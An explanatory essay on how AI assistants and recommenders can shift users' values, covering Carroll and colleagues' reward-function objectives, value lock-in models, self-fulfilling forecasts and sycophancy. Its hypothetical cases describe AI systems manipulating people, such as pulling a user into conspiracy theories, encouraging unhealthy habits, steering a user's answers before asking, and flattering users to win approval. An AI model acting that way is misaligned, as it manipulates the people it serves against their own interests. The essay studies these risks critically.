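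Predictions have therefore been only modestly accurate so far, and most have not concerned the kind of change at issue for the radical and the believer. Language models have predicted some national trends a few years ahead but missed a large reversal. The tests that followed individuals and compared predictions with their later answers about values or moral choices lasted between two weeks and a year.

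Testing a forecast like the one about the believer would take longer but is possible. Researchers could ask an AI to estimate the chance that each of several thousand religious students will lose their faith within five years, keep the forecasts secret so they don't affect the outcome, and question the students again after five years. If the forecasts are good, about 90% of the students given a 90% chance of losing their faith will have lost it. A similar test for the radical would take 28 years. Researchers could get an answer sooner from old panel surveys, but only if the model's training data did not include how politics changed over those years.

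## What happens when the AI itself affects the change

Researchers can keep a forecast secret while they test it, but an assistant acts on its predictions, and its actions may change the person. When Alice asked her AI to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food and then asked for some, the difficulty seemed to be which request to follow. Carroll and colleagues complicate the case by supposing that the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction and learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy habits, and she ends up truly satisfied. A forecast that she would stop caring about her diet would have been accurate, partly because the assistant caused the change.

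L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Alice's assistant passes that test. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a nudge could pass this test because it manipulated the person's preferences, and he suggested that she should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Alice's assistant fails this second test, because Alice would probably have been horrified at the time she asked for help.

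### A person whose values can move

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can shift. The probabilities then take the form

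T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition probability is the chance that the world goes from state s to s′, and the person from θ to θ′, when the AI takes action a. As in ParetoUD, each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores every step. The health-conscious Alice can therefore give a low score to a burger that a later Alice will enjoy.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Alice's problem is ambiguous because refusing the burger is best under one of her reward functions and ordering it is best under another.

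Treating her state of mind as a fact about the world, and using a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designers still have to decide which state of mind to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues show that the seemingly neutral choice, using whichever one she is in at the time, can reward the AI for changing her.

The model assumes that the AI already knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change her. A real AI would have to learn these, and existing methods would not separate her values from her moods, biases and false beliefs. The simplification makes the result stronger, because her reward functions still conflict even when the AI knows everything about them.

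### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his original state of mind whenever it leaves him alone. His two reward functions score the AI's actions as follows.

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's original values | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI scores each step by the values Bob has at that step. The first conspiracy video costs 100, because he still has his original values when he sees it. Every later one earns 100. Over n steps, showing him the videos is worth

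−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200

while leaving him alone is worth 10n. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves him alone. With three they are 100 and 30, and it converts him. The longer it expects to deal with Bob, the more it gains by changing him.

A defender of this method might say that the original Bob understated his objection. If he hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have given the first video a much lower score. But he would then be choosing his score to outweigh those of his later self, who could raise his own scores in reply, and the two could continue this indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

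The same method can favor influencing a person even when both the original and the influenced self would rather be left alone. In another example, the original self rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, and the influenced self rates them 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 + 5, or 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. Influence scores higher only because the influenced self rates both options higher. Pettigrew's weighted sum also depends on how the selves' scales compare, but here the AI can exploit the difference by moving the person onto the scale with higher numbers.

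Bob's case also shows why a better formula may not be enough. Diana, who uses the AI personal trainer, doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them and is glad of the ones she got earlier. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat nudging Diana and converting Bob alike. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not convert Bob. They are relying on facts about exercise and conspiracy theories that the numbers leave out, and designers would have to find and include all such facts in advance.

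### When the AI serves the original values

Scoring every step by the values Bob starts with works if those are his original values. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep showing him the videos, and if he happens to recover, it will try to convert him back. This is lock-in, and asking him again every year may not end it, because the influenced Bob will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences at the outset. If the user approves of his unhealthy habits of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

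An AI that serves a person's original values can also push him away from them. Derek, the reluctant poet, would dislike the life he now aspires to. An AI that scores everything by his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him writing, even though each step of that life scores −10 by the values he comes to hold. His hatred of poetry is a side effect that doesn't change the AI's score.

The AI may even need to change someone's values to give him what he originally wanted. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. If the AI makes him anxious about dehydration, he will aim for three units and drink two. That is perfect by his original standard, but he is now worried and falling short of his new one, and he rates his situation at −5.

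### Seven ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these, each of which specifies whose values should be used to judge a step. ParetoUD, which gives every possible self a veto, leaves both Bob and Derek alone. The other seven correspond roughly to views already described.

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Nearest view | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
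| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Present values decide | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Makes him a poet |
| Final | The person's at the end | Later values govern | Converts him | Pushes him to write until the last step |
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Every self gets a weight | Converts him if there are more than two steps | Leaves him alone |
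| Natural-shift | Those he would have had without the AI | The process of change matters | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how his values develop | The process matters, more strictly | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Present values decide, with the present moving forward | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Makes him a poet |
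| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Idealised values | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |

Some of these matches are inexact. In Pettigrew's sum, each self judges the whole outcome, but under the real-time objective, each self judges only the steps it lives through. The natural-shift objective accepts any change the AI did not cause, including Elsa's conversion by the jazz cult, which Ammann would reject. The privileged objective is only as good as the values the designers choose. Even good values can have Derek's problem if pursuing them makes the person stop holding them.

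The constrained objective is the only one of the seven under which the AI leaves both men alone whatever their starting point. This is because the AI does nothing in most of the examples under this objective, so it would not nudge Diana either.

Companies already train AI in ways that resemble several of the objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over a long period resembles the real-time objective, because users click according to their tastes at the time. Companies train many language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. This resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Learning someone's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy those preferences over long conversations resembles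 the initial objective.

These comparisons depend on strong assumptions, for example that the system can tell each person's state of mind. Real training data mix judgements from many people at different times. Carroll and colleagues think training on this mix would produce an arbitrary compromise among the judgements, which would be unlikely to resolve anyone's conflict correctly.

### How far ahead the AI looks

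Bob's AI converts him only when it has more than two steps, which suggests a short planning horizon as a solution. Carroll and colleagues prove a result that partly supports this idea. In their simple cases, a person has two possible reward functions and one action changes her permanently. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy under the real-time objective will change her, provided the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the gain adds up with each later step.

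But a short horizon can create other kinds of influence. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait erodes users' trust over time. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A system that plans further ahead, however, might learn to make people addicted, which a system planning one click ahead could do only by accident, so no single horizon rules out both problems.

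It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A recommender might choose videos one at a time, each time picking the one after which it estimates people will stay on the site longest. How long they stay depends on the videos that follow. If the company repeatedly retrains the system on the results of its own choices, and its estimates are accurate enough, it will come to behave as if it planned the whole session. In practice the estimates are noisy and audiences change, so real recommenders may not get that far.

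### The change that would have happened anyway

To measure how much an AI has influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use the "natural" development of her values when the AI does nothing as their baseline. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of the different paths her values could take, even as a side effect.

This baseline has clear advantages. If the radical would have become a conservative anyway, an AI that uses conservative values to score the help it gives her when she is 50 isn't imposing those values on her or holding her to what she thought at 22. It also gains nothing by changing her, because the score depends on the values she would have had without it. And its designers don't have to decide whether radicals or conservatives are right.

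But a change can be natural in this sense and still be bad. The radical might change because of exhaustion and a partisan television channel, or because of a feed that another company designed to persuade her. The baseline also doesn't always stop the AI from influencing people. Derek would keep his ambition if the AI left him alone, so an AI that scores outcomes by his natural values will still push him into a life he hates.

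The constrained objective avoids this by requiring the person's values to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. But it would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist. In this model a state of mind includes beliefs as well as values. The AI therefore could not tell the radical that her tenants' fund gets people evicted if the news would change how she judges the gift, although this is the kind of influence she has most reason to want.

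It is also unclear what "without the AI" means. Researchers who study whether social media amplify certain posts have the same problem. Some compare a platform's recommendations with posts in date order, and others with random posts, a different recommender or no platform at all. For an assistant, the alternative might be another company's assistant, a friend's advice or nothing. Researchers could estimate an assistant's average effect by giving it to some people and not to others, but they would not learn what the radical would otherwise have come to value.

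### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

The believer's AI might influence him just by preparing for the change it predicts. If it expects him to lose his faith, it may suggest fewer churches near his university and more secular clubs. Suppose that 54% of students like him would lose their faith if the AI acted as though they would all keep it, and that every 10 points it adds to its forecast raise the true figure by 4 points. If q is the forecast, the true chance is

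0.54 + 0.4q

An AI that starts by giving students a 54% chance of losing their faith will find that about 76% of them do. If it raises its forecast to 76%, the figure becomes 84%, and if it keeps correcting the forecast to match the outcome, both settle at 90%. The AI then passes the usual test of accuracy, because nine in ten students with a 90% forecast do lose their faith, but 36 of those 90 percentage points come from the AI's own behaviour.

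The AI could instead forecast what will happen if it does nothing to prepare and what will happen if it acts as planned. Here the forecasts are 54% and 90%, and the difference of 36 percentage points is an estimate of the AI's influence. Observing the believer would test only the forecast for what the AI actually does, so the other forecast would have to be tested on students whom the AI treats differently.

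Rewarding an AI for accurate predictions could make matters worse. An AI that always predicts the likelier outcome will be right 54% of the time if it leaves these students alone and 90% of the time once it has settled into steering them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. Such an AI would be rewarded equally whether the believer kept or lost his faith, as long as it predicted the outcome correctly.

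An AI that learns values by asking has a similar problem. Suppose it will ask the believer at 25 whether he wants a religious or a secular life, and then serve the answer. It can provide 10 units of what he wants if he chooses a secular life but only 4 if he chooses a religious one. If r is the chance that he gives the secular answer, the AI's expected score is

10r + 4(1 − r) = 4 + 6r

Raising r from 54% to 90% increases the score from 7.24 to 9.4, so the AI gains by steering him before it asks. It might choose when to ask, how to word the question or whom he spends time with beforehand. Armstrong identified this kind of motive in his 2015 paper on value selection. While an agent is still learning its future values, it acts on its current ones, and the conflict between the two gives it a reason to manipulate what it learns.

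Armstrong's remedy was an "indifferent" agent, which gains nothing by changing the answer. In this example, the designers could give the AI 6 extra points whenever the believer chooses a religious life, so that both answers earn it 10. Its score would then give it no reason to steer him, but also no reason to warn him if somebody else were steering him. Designers who want the AI to protect him would have to reward that separately.

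### Lock-in without a motive

An AI can keep someone's values from changing even if it gains nothing by it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, researchers at Google DeepMind modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values, V, and the assistant's record of them, M, are points in a space of possible values. A third point, E, represents the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions, which change gradually and occasionally jump.

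At each step, the assistant moves its record some of the way towards the person's current values:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

A high λ means that the assistant learns quickly. The person's values move towards the new conditions by w(E − V) as she learns from experience, and towards the assistant's record by α(M − V) because she relies on an assistant that treats her according to that record. Neighbours and random exploration also affect her values.

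Leaving those last two influences out, one can work out from the equations how far she falls behind when conditions change at a steady speed, v. The assistant's record ends up trailing her values by v/λ, and her values trail the conditions by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the gap is v/w. If w is 0.1, she is ten steps behind the times. With an influential assistant that learns slowly (α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1), the gap is four times as large and she is forty steps behind. If the assistant updates its record completely at every step, so that λ is 1, she is only thirteen steps behind.

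The paper reaches a similar conclusion from a fuller analysis and simulations. An assistant whose influence stays fixed can obstruct people's adaptation to new conditions and lead to lock-in for individuals and groups, and the researchers think more adaptive assistants may be preferable. In the model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. This can create "trust traps", in which a person and her assistant both fall behind changing conditions while she goes on trusting it, so her trust is poor evidence that it is serving her well.

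The main weakness of this evidence is that the equations assume that assistants pull people towards their past values. The simulations show what would follow from that pull, but measuring its strength would take experiments with people. A person in the model also incurs a loss when her values differ from those that fit her society. The researchers say they intend no ethical claim by this and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, so the radical might be right to remain forty steps behind. An assistant that learns instantly has a different weakness. If a persuasive feed changed a person's values overnight, the assistant would serve the new ones the next morning.

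### Evidence that AI changes minds

The practical effect of assistants depends on how easily they change what people think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites three experiments. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

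The last result is the reverse of Bob's case. The same ability to change minds could draw someone into conspiracy theories or out of them, and an AI under the constrained objective could do neither. All three experiments measured opinions or beliefs, which can change while a person's basic values stay the same. Someone who stops believing in a secret plot, for example, may have discovered that it isn't real without changing their values. The results are good evidence that AI can change what people think in the short term, but only indirect evidence that it could turn a radical into a conservative over decades. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

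Models can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. Carroll and colleagues regard it as a documented case of undesirable influence that the final objective would lead us to expect. If training rewards answers that people approve of after reading them, a model can earn approval by being right, but also by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

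Sycophancy is not always evidence that a model has changed someone's mind, though. A model that agrees with the radical about inheritance may win her approval because she already held that view. Constant agreement might still affect her values over time by keeping her from hearing the objections that would have made her reconsider. That would look more like lock-in than conversion, and someone who checked only whether her opinions had changed would miss it.

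### Governing how preferences form

If some influence is unavoidable, designers might try to regulate it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as controlling how an AI affects people's preferences over time. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, and an AI may affect one without affecting the others. Alice's assistant mainly affects what she wants to eat, while the believer's may affect how he sees himself.

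They also argue that people often form preferences while acting and answering questions. After choosing, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preferences were weak. More people favour a medical treatment when doctors describe the same results in terms of survival rather than deaths. Asking someone what she wants can therefore change what she wants. This is awkward for an AI that asks questions to avoid imposing values, because it still has to choose how and when to ask. It might ask in several ways and look for answers that stay the same.

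Kanwal and Tran want an AI's influence to leave people's values coherent, endorsed on reflection and grounded in good evidence. They also want the AI to limit manipulation and leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain. Their standard is more permissive than the constrained objective, since it would let the AI tell the radical about the evictions. But it would not let the AI exploit her tiredness to change her politics.

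The conditions can conflict. Sceptical arguments might leave the believer's opinions better grounded in evidence but his life less coherent. His endorsement is also not an independent check if the AI has helped to shape him. The influenced Bob, for example, might be coherent and endorse every video he sees. Judging his case would require asking whether the videos were true and whether he would have agreed to the process beforehand, and the AI that showed him the videos should not be the only one to answer those questions.

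Carroll and colleagues show that problems arise even for an AI whose designers care only about the user's welfare. Companies also have their own reasons to influence people. A company that earns money from Alice's takeaway orders would profit from soothing her worries about her health, and it could truthfully report that she was more satisfied than before.
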